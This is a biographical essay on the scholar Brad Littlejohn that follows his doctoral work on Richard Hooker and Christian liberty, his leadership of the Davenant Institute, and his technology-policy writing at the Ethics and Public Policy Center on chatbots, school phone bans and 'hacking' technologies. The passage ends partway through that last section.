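# Brad Littlejohn: From Richard Hooker Scholar to Technology Policy

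## Early training and the doctoral thesis on Richard Hooker

Brad Littlejohn (born 1987), who publishes academic work as W. Bradford Littlejohn, is an American Protestant scholar of political theology, the study of political authority, law and freedom in light of Christian doctrine. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Richard Hooker, a theologian of the Elizabethan Church of England, and submitted it to the University of Edinburgh in November 2013. That year he also founded the Davenant Institute, which teaches and publishes older Protestant theology, and he ran it until 2024. From 2022 to 2025 he was a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, where he worked on technology and family policy. He has since worked at American Compass, a conservative think tank best known for its work on economics.

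Littlejohn kept returning to the vocabulary of his early research on Hooker, most directly in two books for general readers, *The Two Kingdoms: A Guide for the Perplexed* and *Called to Freedom*.

### First degrees, first book and the route to Hooker

According to a bookseller's author note, Littlejohn earned a BA and an MA from New Saint Andrews College, a small college in Moscow, Idaho. The college is Reformed, the branch of Protestantism that descends from Calvin and other Swiss and Rhineland reformers. His first book, *The Mercersburg Theology and the Quest for Reformed Catholicity* (2009), is about a nineteenth-century movement at the German Reformed seminary in Mercersburg, Pennsylvania. Its leaders, John Williamson Nevin and Philip Schaff, defended the sacraments and the historic church against the revivalism of their day. The book was an early exercise in what theologians call retrieval,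 the use of older theologians' arguments to address present questions.

In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *The Freedom of a Christian Commonwealth*, Littlejohn (2013) says that his doctorate began as an attempt to refute *Natural Law and the Two Kingdoms* (2010), by the American Reformed theologian David VanDrunen. He harshly criticized VanDrunen in print, "intemperately" by his own account. VanDrunen still met him for a beer, and they had what Littlejohn remembers as a somewhat confusing argument about Calvin. Littlejohn's supervisor, the moral theologian Oliver O'Donovan, then insisted that he spend a Christmas break reading all eight books of Hooker's *Of the Lawes of Ecclesiasticall Politie*. Littlejohn thought the assignment absurd because Hooker seemed to have little bearing on his topic, but Hooker became the subject of the thesis. The finished work is still harshly critical of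 VanDrunen, though Littlejohn says that the refutation changed a great deal along the way and that he learned much from him. He submitted the thesis on 11 November 2013; the library record gives the year as 2014.

### Hooker, the Puritans and the conformists

In *Interview with Dr. Bradford Littlejohn on Richard Hooker* (Zaspel, 2017), Littlejohn calls Hooker (1554–1600) probably the foremost theologian of the English Reformation. Hooker wrote for a church that was Protestant in doctrine but had kept its bishops and many old ceremonies. Clergy wore a white surplice, people knelt for communion, and the calendar was full of holy days. The Puritans wanted to abolish these practices, and the more determined among them wanted ministers and elders to govern the church instead of bishops. Their ablest theorist was Thomas Cartwright. The conformists defended the established order and the Queen's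 right to settle it. John Whitgift, later Archbishop of Canterbury, argued against Cartwright in print through the 1570s, and Hooker took up the conformist case in the 1590s.

Both parties were Protestant and argued from the same ideas. Christian liberty is the Reformation doctrine that faith frees a believer's conscience before God, as distinct from civil or political freedom. Calvin divided it into three parts, and Littlejohn gives each a short name. *Justification* means that believers seek assurance before God without relying on the law or their own obedience to it. *Willingness* means that they then obey God's will freely, without being compelled by the law. *Indifference* means that they have no religious obligation before God to choose one course over another in outward matters that are neutral in themselves. Theologians call these matters "things indifferent", or adiaphora. Scripture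 neither commands nor forbids them, so human judgment or authority may settle them.

The Reformers distinguished between two kingdoms, God's inward rule over conscience and his outward rule through human institutions. Much of the thesis depends on where the line between them falls. Luther, and on Littlejohn's reading Calvin too, drew it within the church, with faith on the inward side and church offices, clothing and calendars on the outward side along with the state. Cartwright, and later VanDrunen, drew it between two institutions, with the church as one kingdom and the state as the other.

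### Calvin's warning and VanDrunen's transfer

Littlejohn starts from a passage that Calvin kept word for word in every edition of his *Institutes* from 1536 onwards. In it, Calvin tells readers not to "transfer" the gospel's teaching on spiritual liberty to civil order, as if Christians owed human laws less obedience because their consciences are free. Later writers did so anyway, and over the past century many historians and theologians have credited Calvinism with the birth of liberal politics. Littlejohn admits that Protestantism and the liberal state spread together, and that this needs explaining.

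He also sees why the transfer is tempting. He takes the idea of a clash of loyalties from John Perry, who had written on the theology behind John Locke's politics. A medieval Catholic who obeyed the pope could assume, in principle, that he was obeying God. The Reformers removed that assurance. If Scripture alone declares God's will infallibly, a subject may conclude that God and the prince want different things. Spiritual freedom then seems to need some legal protection.

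VanDrunen's solution assigns each loyalty to a separate sphere. Scripture governs the church, whose ministers may require nothing beyond it, and natural law governs the civil kingdom, whose magistrates leave religion alone. He has a real worry that ministers will claim God's authority when they tell their congregations which political strategy to follow or how to raise children. Littlejohn first objects that VanDrunen misparaphrases Calvin, who had said that believers have no religious obligation "before God" in things indifferent. VanDrunen leaves out "before God", which turns a freedom of the conscience into a freedom from certain kinds of rule inside one institution.

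In the nineteenth century, Charles Hodge argued that the Presbyterian church could set up a mission board because Scripture did not forbid one, but James Henley Thornwell, appealing to Christian liberty, objected that Scripture did not prescribe one. VanDrunen sides with Thornwell. Littlejohn thinks this gets liberty backwards, since a church that may do only what Scripture orders has no things indifferent left, and its members have less freedom to act together in church than as citizens. Thornwell used the same reasoning to keep his church from pronouncing on political and social questions, including slavery.

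This is a persuasive criticism of VanDrunen's reading of Calvin. Littlejohn also objects that VanDrunen bases a religiously neutral state on a specifically Protestant argument, leaving it unclear what supports the state once most citizens reject the theology. The objection is fair, but it is at least as much a problem for anyone who recommends Hooker, whose commonwealth had one established church and no plan for tolerating others.

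### Cartwright's search for certainty

Littlejohn discusses VanDrunen in a thesis about the 1590s because he thinks Cartwright made many of the same arguments four centuries earlier. Cartwright's motive was pastoral. He believed that Christians want to be sure of pleasing God in every action, and that only God's word can give them that certainty. He also believed that a good law leaves as little as possible to anyone's discretion. Since God had given ancient Israel detailed rules and could not love the church less, Cartwright concluded that Scripture had to contain detailed rules for the church as well.

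Cartwright used this reasoning where he had little biblical text to rely on. He complained that congregations could not hear a minister who stood at the far end of the chancel. Common sense would have been enough to support the point, but he cited the verse in Acts in which Peter stands up in the midst of the disciples, and called it an unchangeable rule. When Whitgift asked how he knew that the apostles' churches examined people before admitting them to communion, Cartwright replied that those churches did everything necessary, that examination was necessary where someone's knowledge was in doubt, and that they had therefore done it.

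Littlejohn thinks the programme defeated itself. The movement began by defending conscience against the Queen but ended up giving the clergy authority over it. More exact rules gave anxious believers more ways to break them, and in practice it was the ministers who interpreted the rules for everyone else. Cartwright wrote that rulers should throw down their crowns before the ministers. He also denied that any magistrate could spare a blasphemer or a stubborn idolater whom God's law had condemned to death.

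The thesis is only slightly less critical of the conformists. When pressed to explain how vestments built anyone up in faith, Whitgift answered that they did so because preaching did and the law required vestments for preaching, an argument that would have justified any garment the Queen chose.

### Hooker's reply

As Littlejohn reconstructs it, Hooker answered both parties by separating three questions they had treated as one: whether an act is good, bad or neutral in itself, whether Scripture addresses it, and whether salvation depends on it. The answers need not match. God told Aaron what to wear as a priest, yet priestly clothing remained neutral in itself. Lying to a neighbour may not shut anyone out of heaven, but it is still wrong. Scripture is complete for its God-given purpose of teaching what people need for salvation and could not have worked out for themselves. On most other things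 they must also use reason, which Hooker regarded as God's gift and a share in God's own wisdom.

Hooker then classed the visible church as a human society. God alone knows who belongs to the inward church, but the outward one is a "politique societie" with officers and procedures, and human law governs it. Hooker even allowed that some commands in Scripture could lapse, depending on their purpose. A command God gives without a reason, such as the one about the forbidden tree in Eden, stands until God lifts it. A command with a temporary purpose, such as Israel's ceremonial law, expires with that purpose. A command with a lasting purpose stays in force while it serves that purpose, but people may alter it if circumstances change and it no longer does. Hooker thought that some of the apostles' instructions to the early church might need changing on those grounds. Littlejohn grants that people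 will struggle to agree on which ones.

The quarrel over holy days illustrates the method. Cartwright argued that God left believers free on all other days when he ordained the Sabbath, and that the church may no more take away a liberty God has granted than cancel a duty God has imposed. On this view, the church could not create holy days. Whitgift had answered briefly that the magistrate has authority over bodily affairs and may call people away from work or send them to it.

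Hooker began by generalising Cartwright's principle. If whatever God's law leaves open belonged to each individual, and no authority could restrict it, then no human law could stand, because human laws govern exactly those matters. Families, colleges, armies and kingdoms would break up. Hooker therefore held that when Scripture is silent, the liberty belongs to the community, which may limit its members for the common benefit as far as equity allows. He also argued that holy days are worth having, because all created things need a rhythm of action and rest, pagan peoples keep festivals too, and the Christian year helps people remember God's acts of redemption. But holy days are not necessary to salvation, and lawmakers can forbid work on them without teaching that God's favour depends on resting.

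Littlejohn reports a good rejoinder from Cartwright's side. The Puritans applied their principle only to spiritual matters and the public order of the church, and left the magistrate free in civil matters, so the armies and colleges were never in danger. Hooker's alarm is justified only if church rules and civil rules are the same kind of thing. The two sides disagreed on exactly this, so where the line between the two kingdoms falls matters a great deal to Hooker's case.

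### Obedience and the charge of quietism

Holy days also illustrate a distinction central to the thesis, between an individual's liberty and an institution's liberty to make rules for its members. Hooker defended the institution's liberty. Critics can object that if freedom lies in the conscience and law governs only outward acts, a subject can count as perfectly free while doing whatever the prince says. Inward freedom then becomes an excuse for political quietism, the habit of leaving public questions to those in charge. Littlejohn himself makes this charge against the earlier conformists. Luther's free Christian looks for ways to serve his neighbour, while Whitgift's waits for authority to tell him what love requires. The historian Peter Lake judged that by 1593 leading conformists were close to both religious quietism and political absolutism.

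Littlejohn answers that Hooker restored willingness, the second part of Calvin's doctrine. If Christian obedience must be free and rest on understanding, then the defenders of a law owe reasons to the people who object to it. Hooker gave those reasons at great length. He argued that ceremonies and music do people good because human beings learn through their senses as well as through sermons. He also lowered the standard of proof, arguing that a probable reason is enough in practical affairs and that demanding scriptural certainty for every action leaves weak consciences in "infinite perplexities".

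For Puritans still unconvinced by all this, Hooker had an argument from consent. A law is the act of the whole political body, so every member has a share in making it, and the law is "even your deed also". Parliament acts for people who are absent. The king's power came originally from the community, which makes him greater than any one subject but less than all of them together. Hooker allowed people to disobey a law they firmly believed to be against God's law, but only if they had a conclusive argument. Anyone with merely probable objections had to defer to the public judgment.

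Littlejohn asks whether this reasoning could justify meek submission to real tyranny and notes that Hooker offers no doctrine of resistance. Another Hooker scholar, Daniel Eppley, argues that on Hooker's premises no private person's reasoning can count against the Crown in Parliament. Littlejohn replies that Eppley forces scattered remarks into syllogisms, but concedes that Eppley may have found some genuine inconsistency.

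The answer deals with passivity better than with submission. Hooker's subject thinks about the law and is entitled to reasons for it, which is more than Whitgift offered. But he still has to obey, partly because his ancestors consented. Presbyterians imprisoned for their views on bishops had some reason to doubt that the law was their own act. Littlejohn himself records that the authorities had turned to imprisonment and interrogation to break the Presbyterian organisation in the years before Hooker published.

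Hooker's commonwealth was not secular either, because he held that Christ rules both church and state as redeemer. Cartwright had taught that Christ rules the church as redeemer but the state only as the eternal Son and creator, which leaves the state no specifically Christian work to do. VanDrunen adopted this distinction in 2010 and, according to Littlejohn, later dropped it without saying so. Hooker mocked the idea that God appointed kings only to fatten men like hogs, but he did not conclude that civil law must come out of the Bible. He thought that grace perfects nature without replacing it, so Scripture clarifies and corrects what reason can already partly see. Littlejohn sees this as a promising precursor of modern liberal freedoms that stays Christian at its foundation. His claim is plausible for government by consent and under law, but much weaker for freedom of worship.

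### The book and its reception

Eerdmans published the revised thesis as *The Peril and Promise of Christian Liberty* (Littlejohn, 2017). The Church Times reviewer described the book as expanded and reshaped but essentially the original thesis, and recommended it as a good, clear guide to the Puritans. Reading Religion's reviewer pointed out that Hooker barely appears before the fourth chapter, and left the finer points of interpreting him to others. The last chapter, which Mars Hill Audio summarised, compares the Elizabethan dispute with Isaiah Berlin's 1958 distinction between negative liberty, the absence of interference, and positive liberty, the power to direct one's own life.

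The Canadian distributor Fitzhenry carries warm praise from O'Donovan, who supervised the thesis and so is hardly an independent judge. According to the blurb beside it, certain forms of Puritan legalism threatened Christian liberty far more than meddling monarchs did. This is true to Hooker's view, and it is easier to accept if liberty means peace of conscience than if it includes freedom from imprisonment.

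Hooker specialists disagree about what kind of Protestant he was. Lake once wrote that Hooker had in effect "invented Anglicanism", because he gave ceremonies a religious meaning that earlier English Protestants had denied them. Lake later called the phrase an unwise experiment in "sound bite history". Torrance Kirby, whose letters helped Littlejohn with his research, argues from Hooker's doctrine of the two kingdoms that he was a Reformed theologian in all essentials. Hooker's contemporaries also questioned his position, and in 1599 a group of anonymous English Protestants accused him of abandoning Reformed teaching.

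Littlejohn sides with Kirby but accepts much of Lake's argument, including that Hooker raised the value of ceremony. He argues that for Hooker ceremonies help people grow in holiness but never put them right with God, which leaves the central Protestant doctrine untouched, and he finds Calvin describing the purpose of church rites in similar terms. He also objects to the standard other scholars use to judge whether Hooker was Reformed. Nigel Voak, who thinks Hooker broke with the Reformed tradition at crucial points, compares him almost entirely with Calvin. Voak's book on Hooker and Reformed theology mentions Heinrich Bullinger twice, Peter Martyr Vermigli once and Girolamo Zanchi not at all, though all three were major Reformed writers and the last two, like Hooker, drew heavily on medieval philosophy. This is Littlejohn's best point in the dispute because it removes the assumption that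 a theologian who relied on Aquinas must have been leaving the Reformed tradition, though it does not settle every doctrine Voak raises.

Two other books were part of the same effort. *Richard Hooker: A Companion to His Life and Work* (2015) is a short introduction, which the Church Times reviewer found readable and thought was aimed at Americans. *Richard Hooker and Reformed Orthodoxy* (2017), which Littlejohn edited with Scott Kindred-Barnes, collects essays on Hooker's place among Reformed theologians.

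## Founding and running the Davenant Institute, 2013 to 2024

Littlejohn set up an organisation to bring older Protestant theology back into use before he had handed in his thesis. Alastair Roberts, a theologian who taught for it, writes in Patheos' *Davenant House* (2017) that the idea came in the spring of 2013 and that the founders incorporated it as the Davenant Trust that September. The group had already held its first conference, the Convivium Calvinisticum. According to Reformed Churchmen's *The Davenant Trust* (2014), which reprints an announcement from that March, the Trust was Littlejohn's "brainchild" and most of its board members wrote for a website called The Calvinist International. The Trust took in $18,000 in 2013 and spent less than $2,000, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Davenant Institute Inc*. It later changed its name to the Davenant Institute.

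In The Christian Post's *Scholars Translate Richard Hooker's 'Laws' Modern English to Equip Protestants*, Littlejohn explained why he had started the institute. Young Protestant intellectuals were drifting towards Roman Catholicism or Eastern Orthodoxy because their own faith seemed to have no history. He also thought that the crumbling of the Religious Right had left many Christians unsure whether they belonged in politics. The institute's official purpose, according to Charity Navigator's *Davenant Institute Inc*, is to prepare evangelical and Reformed Christians for church leadership and civic life through research into early Protestant theology, ethics and law.

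The founders took the name from John Davenant, a seventeenth-century Bishop of Salisbury. He was a British delegate to the Synod of Dort, the 1618–19 assembly where the Reformed churches ruled on predestination, and took a middle position on whether Christ died for everyone or only for the elect. Roberts says the founders admired how Davenant handled disagreement. Littlejohn had argued that Christians often try to make peace by staying vague, whereas Davenant defined the points in dispute so exactly that they narrowed to a manageable size.

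The Davenant Institute accepts a broad range of confessions, from the Lutheran Augsburg Confession through the Church of England's Thirty-Nine Articles to the London Baptist Confession. These differ on infant baptism and the Lord's Supper, so the institute can uphold all of them only by keeping to the doctrines they share.

### Conferences, a house and an online college

The Convivium became an annual event, with papers, meals and beer. Littlejohn had defended Torrance Kirby's reading of Hooker, and Kirby was an early speaker and later sat on the board. In 2014 the Trust sponsored three conferences, two of them with other organisations. It also backed Wenden House, a project to translate sixteenth-century texts, as Reformed Churchmen (2014) reported that April. The Trust published its first book the same year and soon offered online courses in theological Latin.

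The group held its early conferences at a cottage in the foothills of the Blue Ridge Mountains in South Carolina. When the owners put the cottage up for sale in 2015, the Trust decided to buy it, and it opened in 2016 as Davenant House, a residential study centre. Most of the money was evidently borrowed, although Roberts recalls that the funds came readily. In June 2015 the Trust had assets of $17,112 and no debts. A year later it had assets of $305,901 and owed $303,241.

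The house was modeled on L'Abri, the network of Christian study communities that the American pastor Francis Schaeffer started in Switzerland. In the summer of 2017 Roberts led a ten-day course and a five-week course, in which students read and argued, worked on the land, cooked and prayed together. He compared much Christian teaching to a medicine cabinet from which believers learned to take the right remedy for each bad philosophy. He said that nobody becomes healthy on medicine alone, and the house was supposed to form habits as well as opinions.

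The magazine *Ad Fontes* ("to the sources", a Renaissance and Reformation slogan) was a monthly in 2017 and later became a quarterly with a print edition. Davenant Press published new books, essay collections and editions of old texts. Christianity Today reviewed one of its collections, *People of the Promise*, on the Protestant doctrine of the church. In 2020 the institute opened Davenant Hall, an online graduate college, with two degree programmes, and it added six certificates in 2023–24. The institute's total programme income roughly quadrupled, from $62,635 in the year to June 2020 to $245,587 in the year to June 2023.

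The institute's total revenue was below $200,000 a year until 2019. It reached $989,164 in the year to June 2022, fell to $720,053, then rose to $1.26 million in the year Littlejohn left. Cause IQ's *Davenant Institute* lists eight employees at that point. Littlejohn drew no pay in any year up to June 2021 for which ProPublica lists officers' compensation. He received $12,000 the next year, $47,355 the year after and $60,289 in his last. By these figures the institute was a small charity, though it produced a great deal for its size and has called itself an internationally recognised leader in Protestant thinking.

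A grant from the Lilly Endowment, a large Indianapolis foundation, clearly improved the institute's finances. Lilly Endowment's *Approvals 2023* (2024) lists $440,000 for the institute under a programme to help organisations strengthen local congregations. This was more than the institute had raised from all its donors in the year to June 2023. The grant was modest for Lilly, which made 104 such grants of up to $1.25 million, most of them more than twice as large.

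### Hooker in modern English

The project closest to Littlejohn's thesis was a modern-English edition of Hooker's *Laws*. The first volume, *Radicalism: When Reform Becomes Revolution*, contained only Hooker's preface. Brown (2016) welcomed it in *Radicalism* when it came out. More short volumes followed, and in February 2019 the press combined them in a single 347-page book, which contains the preface and the first four of Hooker's eight books (Davenant Institute, *The Laws of Ecclesiastical Polity in Modern English*, 2019).

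Littlejohn worked on the modern version of Hooker with Brian Marr, an editor at a Christian publisher, and Bradley Belschner, a systems analyst. They met three times a week and went through the text sentence by sentence. The Christian Post printed a sample. Hooker had told the "vulgar sort" among the Puritans that to the trial of even the least part of their cause "a great deal more appertaineth than their conceit doth reach unto". In the new version, he tells the "uneducated" that even the smallest change they want involves "all sorts of debated issues that you have not conception of". A modern reader can follow this at once, but it conveys only that the case is complicated and loses Hooker's point that these people were not equipped to judge it, since "trial" meant testing.

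Littlejohn knew that the translation would lose something. In his introduction to the second volume, Hooker's *Divine Law and Human Nature* (2017), he says that Hooker's long sentences carry part of the meaning and that the translation should lead readers to the original. He wanted to make Hooker accessible to pastors and ordinary readers, because even specialists admitted that hardly anyone outside their field could still read him. Retrieval depends on this work because a theologian can use an old argument in a present dispute only if the other participants can read it.

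The second volume contains Hooker's theory of law, which Littlejohn summarises for newcomers. God acts by an eternal law, and every creature follows a form of law suited to it. Plants, animals and stones obey the law of nature without knowing it, and angels obey a heavenly law without fail. Human beings can discover the law of reason by thinking about what is good for them, and it includes the duties to love God and one's neighbour. Divine law covers what they can learn only by revelation. Human law consists of practical judgments that communities draw from both reason and revelation. Communities need it because people agree on general principles but disagree about particulars, and because societies differ and keep changing.

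Littlejohn wanted this theory back in pulpits and classrooms. He complained that Protestants thought they had to choose between following modern theologians who distrusted natural law, such as Karl Barth and Cornelius Van Til, and reading Aquinas in secret, when they had a natural-law tradition of their own. He also took from Hooker a clever argument against people who treat Scripture as God's only revelation. On some matters the Bible gives no direction, and there these people must suppose that God has left them to their own wits, so even the strictest biblicist ends up with a part of life that is wholly secular. Hooker avoids this by counting reason as a way God teaches. The argument works only if the Bible is silent on some matters, which Cartwright was very reluctant to admit.

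In an editorial for the *Winter 2023* issue of Ad Fontes, senior editor Rhys Laverty argued that retrieval has limits. He said the reform movements that failed worst had tried to return to a particular era, while the better ones honoured what they inherited and adapted it to their own day. Littlejohn's use of Hooker's politics fits the second description. He told The Christian Post that Americans had an "anti-government reflex", and that anyone who objects to bad government needs an account of what government is for. Hooker supplies one, but he was writing for the side in power, and readers who know his quarrel with the Puritans only from his preface will know them only as he chose to describe them.

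### *The Two Kingdoms: A Guide for the Perplexed*

In April 2017 Davenant Press published a book of about 120 pages in which Littlejohn restates the two-kingdoms doctrine for general readers. According to the chapter list in Faithlife's *The Two Kingdoms*, he traces the idea from Luther through Calvin to Hooker, then applies it to the church, the state and the market.

Littlejohn was responding to a quarrel among American Reformed Christians. VanDrunen and others at Westminster Seminary California wanted churches to stop trying to "transform" the culture, and their critics accused them of withdrawing from public life. Littlejohn argues that both sides had missed the original doctrine. He calls its inward kingdom vertical and its outward one horizontal, and treats them as two dimensions of one Christian life. In a passage quoted in The Irresponsible Reader's *The Two Kingdoms*, he warns that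 confusing the two risks "libertinism or legalism, triumphalism or despair". Calvin had warned against applying the freedom of conscience to civil order. The opposite mistake is to apply outward rules to the conscience and think that God's favour depends on keeping them.

Because the visible church belongs mostly to the horizontal kingdom, ministers lose their claim to govern the spiritual one, and a congregation no longer needs a biblical text to justify each of its practices. Civil government is limited to maintaining the created order and leaves the redemption of society to God. Natural law is in principle enough to guide the government, though Scripture helps.

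Kyle Dillon, a Presbyterian pastor in Memphis who reviewed the book for the online magazine Mere Orthodoxy, liked the history and much of the practical advice but thought that Littlejohn had turned Christian liberty from a doctrine that restrains rulers into one that gives them permission. Dillon understands things indifferent as matters on which believers may follow their own consciences, so a church that imposes rules about them binds the conscience. Littlejohn thinks authorities may regulate these matters because a rule about conduct does not bind the conscience. He writes of a "creative tension" between the magistrate's right to command in such matters and the individual's right to decide when a command has gone too far, and Dillon asks why this is not simply a contradiction.

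He has found the weak point. In the thesis, Littlejohn says Hooker's answer was that lawmakers owe their subjects reasons and must rule by consent. This affects how authorities make rules about indifferent things but does little to limit how many they make.

Dillon also doubts that natural law can do what Littlejohn wants. Many people now reject the idea that nature has purposes, as in disputes over gender, and they are hardly more likely to accept an argument from natural law than one from the Bible. Prejudice can also pass for natural law, and it is unclear who decides what that law contains. Dillon prefers to speak of Augustine's two cities, Christ's rule over everything and Satan's rebellion, and to ground politics more openly in revelation. His doubts about persuasion apply at least as much to his own proposal, since people who reject natural law are unlikely to accept revelation instead.

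Collins (2017), in *Review of Bradford Littlejohn's Two Kingdoms*, reached a similar verdict in a single paragraph. He judged the history more accurate than VanDrunen's but called the applications "a mixed bag". He recommended the book as an introduction to the debate, though it had not convinced him that two kingdoms were the best model.

### Teaching posts and the handover

Littlejohn taught for Davenant Hall and at several other institutions. The American Mind lists him, during his presidency, as visiting assistant professor of political theory at Patrick Henry College, a Christian college in Virginia. He also taught at the Spokane branch of Moody Bible Institute and at Bethlehem College and Seminary. Union's undated profile, *Dr Brad Littlejohn*, describes him as Davenant's president and a former headmaster of Loudoun Classical School, so he had left the school by early 2024.

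Littlejohn sent the institute's board his letter of resignation on 22 January 2024. He had held an EPPC fellowship alongside the presidency since 2022. In the passage of the letter printed in the Davenant Institute's *Leadership Transition and the Next Ten Years* (2024), he called the decision "the right thing at the right time". He wrote that it was "probably long overdue" for his family and that he looked forward to being a fuller part of his children's lives. He agreed to help with the transition for three to six months.

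On 8 February the institute named its vice president, Colin Redemer, as executive director. Redemer had joined in 2017 as its first outside employee and had co-founded Davenant Hall. The board accepted his resignation ten weeks later, on 19 April. The Davenant Institute (2024) described his leaving as a mutual decision and said that he and the board shared a commitment to the mission and vision but "differed on how best to achieve them". The announcement gave no details. Nathan Johnson, the provost of Davenant Hall, took over as interim director.

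Later in 2024, after a search, the Davenant Institute appointed Wyatt Graham, a former board member, as executive director. It also gave up the house in South Carolina. Jady Koch, whom Littlejohn had recruited to the board, became president late in 2025. Koch is an Anglican rector in Hillsdale, Michigan, with a doctorate from Berlin on the distinction between law and gospel. In the Davenant Institute's *Announcing our new president, Jady Koch*, the chairman, Scott Pryor, described Koch's plans as "continuity and deepening".

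## From theology to technology policy at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, 2022 to 2025

Littlejohn was still running the Davenant Institute when the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) made him a fellow on 1 March 2022. EPPC is donor-funded, has a few dozen scholars, and aims to apply what it calls the Judeo-Christian moral tradition to law, culture and politics. Littlejohn joined its Evangelicals in Civic Life programme, which EPPC's president, Ryan T. Anderson, had been rebuilding.

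EPPC (2022) announced that Littlejohn's research would help public leaders understand the historical and intellectual roots of a breakdown in public trust, social cohesion and sound government. Technology was not part of this planned research, although EPPC listed "the moral architecture of digital technology" among the subjects he had already written about.

Littlejohn's publications shifted toward technology between 2022 and 2024. EPPC's *Brad Littlejohn* lists nine pieces from March and April 2022, on subjects such as Ukraine, climate change and European conservatism, and none is about technology. Of the twelve pieces it lists from June to early August 2024, six are about phones, pornography, chatbots or other digital subjects.

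His job title changed later, and sources from the time describe it differently. In August 2024 EPPC still described him as a fellow in the evangelical programme. That November he told the Supreme Court that he "assists" EPPC's Technology and Human Flourishing Project, and early in 2025 The New Atlantis' *Brad Littlejohn* listed him as a fellow in that project. A WORLD column from March 2025 still listed him in the evangelical programme. The later biography in EPPC's *Brad Littlejohn* gives both programmes for 2022 to 2025, without separate dates. He most likely took on the technology work formally in the autumn of 2024, some months after resigning from Davenant, and kept his first post.

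Clare Morell, who directed the technology project, was his main collaborator. She was already well known to state legislators. According to the court brief they filed together, her reports and model bills had contributed to laws in 19 states requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, and laws in nine states requiring parental consent for social media.

### Chatbots and the Irishman's stoves

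In "'Friends' that enslave us", a column published on 7 June 2024 in the Christian news magazine WORLD, Littlejohn argued that relationships with AI chatbots offer only an illusion of power and freedom. He returned to the subject in March 2025 in "Falling in love with AI?", also in WORLD, which drew on an essay by the technologist Jaron Lanier.

A chatbot answers at once, never argues back and tries to give its user what he wants. Littlejohn thinks this is fine for turning a spreadsheet into slides but terrible practice for living with people, because other people's annoying quirks and stubbornness force us to grow up and teach us to love them. Following Lanier, he worries less about chatbots sold as girlfriends than about ordinary office assistants. People will spend hours a day with a cheerful helper that remembers everything, and may come to depend on it emotionally. They will also depend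 on the company that programmed it, though they may imagine they no longer depend on anyone.

He adds that once some people take artificial partners, expectations of love will shift for everyone, including people who want nothing to do with AI romance. He compares this with Anderson's argument that legalising same-sex marriage changed the meaning of marriage for heterosexual couples too. The comparison will persuade few readers who reject Anderson's argument, and Littlejohn offers no evidence about how non-users behave. His point about practice does not depend on his claim about non-users. On policy, he asks only that people decide what kind of human future technology should serve and "design and govern" it to match, which gives legislators little specific guidance.

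Littlejohn (2024) wrote *The Irishman's Two Stoves*, a white paper published that August, for church leaders. He complained that churches had replaced prayer books with QR codes without stopping to think, and that pastors were losing their authority to podcasters and Instagram influencers while dealing with marriages that pornography had wrecked. He traced these problems to a false promise of freedom. God, he argued, made human beings free to rule creation as his image-bearers, but within their limits as creatures. In his view, technology tempts them with unlimited freedom, and Adam and Eve had already shown that people grow impatient with the limited freedom they have.

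The title *The Irishman's Two Stoves* comes from a joke in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which an Irishman finds that a new stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that two would heat his house for free. Littlejohn reused the title for a newsletter post in December 2024, where he explains the moral. A new tool makes a craftsman better at his work, but past a certain point it may put him out of a job. Similarly, Facebook may strengthen real friendships before it crowds them out. He applies the same rule to free speech, arguing that a conversation improves as more people with something to contribute join it, but collapses into shouting once nobody can be kept out.

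This is sensible, though Littlejohn admits that it can sound banal. It leaves open where the turning point lies for any particular technology, which is what people usually disagree about, and he tells readers to press both sides on that question. In the case of phones in schools, there was at least some evidence to debate.

### Phones in schools

In *Getting Phones Out of Schools*, Morell (2024) asked states and school districts to ban phones for the whole school day, including lunch and the time between classes. EPPC's archive credits the memo to both Littlejohn and Morell, but the memo lists Morell as the author, "with assistance from" Littlejohn and a research assistant.

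Many schools already banned phones during lessons. Morell thought these bans did too little, because they turned teachers into "phone cops" and their success depended on each teacher's patience. A student who posts a photograph in the hallway spends the start of the next class wondering how people reacted. Children without social media accounts suffer too, since a classmate can film them in the lunchroom or the bathroom.

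Morell's best evidence came from a 2024 study of Norwegian middle schools. After phone bans, bullying fell, girls' grades rose, and girls made 60 percent fewer visits to specialists for psychological symptoms. The effect on grades was largest where students had to hand their phones in or leave them at home. An earlier study from the London School of Economics covered 130,000 pupils at 91 English schools. Morell reports that test scores rose by 6.4 percent after a ban, and by 14 percent among the weakest pupils. The researchers measured these gains as percentages of a standard deviation, a unit for how widely scores are spread, so the improvements were much smaller than her wording suggests.

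Other figures in the memo are weaker evidence. New York City recorded 178 incidents of cyberbullying in 2013–14, when it had a ban, and 804 two years later, after lifting it. The increase comes from one city with nothing to compare it to, and schools may also have become more willing to report incidents.

To make a ban work, Morell advises schools to put phones in lockers or sealed pouches, because a 2017 study led by Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin found that a phone within reach takes up attention even when its owner ignores it. She wants administrators, not individual teachers, to enforce the rule. In Orange County, Florida, penalties range from confiscation to suspension. Parents who worry about reaching a child can call the school office. In an emergency, she argues, a lit or buzzing phone could reveal where students are hiding. She also wants schools to stop requiring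 apps for homework and sports, since a family cannot easily refuse a smartphone when a coach requires one.

The policy spread quickly. When Morell wrote, Louisiana and South Carolina had just announced all-day bans, and the Democratic governors of California and New York were interested. By October 2025, according to Paragon Health Institute, 31 states and the District of Columbia required districts to limit or ban phones in classrooms. EPPC's *Five Key Actions for Schools to Protect Students from Digital Harms* later counted 18 states, plus the District, with all-day bans. Politicians of both parties had already begun to support the policy, so EPPC's memo deserves only a small share of the credit.

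Two weeks after the memo, Littlejohn published his own piece on phone bans and parental choice for the Institute for Family Studies, which had endorsed the memo. EPPC's one-line summary of his argument is that education has always depended on collective action. This resembles Hooker's defence of holy days as a limit that a community may set for the common benefit, but the link is an inference. The memo does not mention Hooker, and its case rests on grades, bullying and mental health.

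### Healing and hacking

Littlejohn's most ambitious statement of his views on technology in these years was *Stop Hacking Humans*, which he wrote with Morell and Emma Waters, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation. The New Atlantis published it on 27 January 2025, a week after Donald Trump returned to office with support from both religious conservatives and technology enthusiasts. *Stop Hacking Humans* argued that the new administration should favour technologies that heal people over those that "hack" them.

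Healing restores a human ability that has failed. A hack satisfies a real desire with a technique that bypasses the ordinary human function. It brings short-term pleasure or profit but threatens the long-term health of the person and society. Painkillers are a reasonable shortcut while an injury mends, but taking oxycodone for life means giving up on getting better. Video calls with grandparents are useful unless they replace visits entirely.

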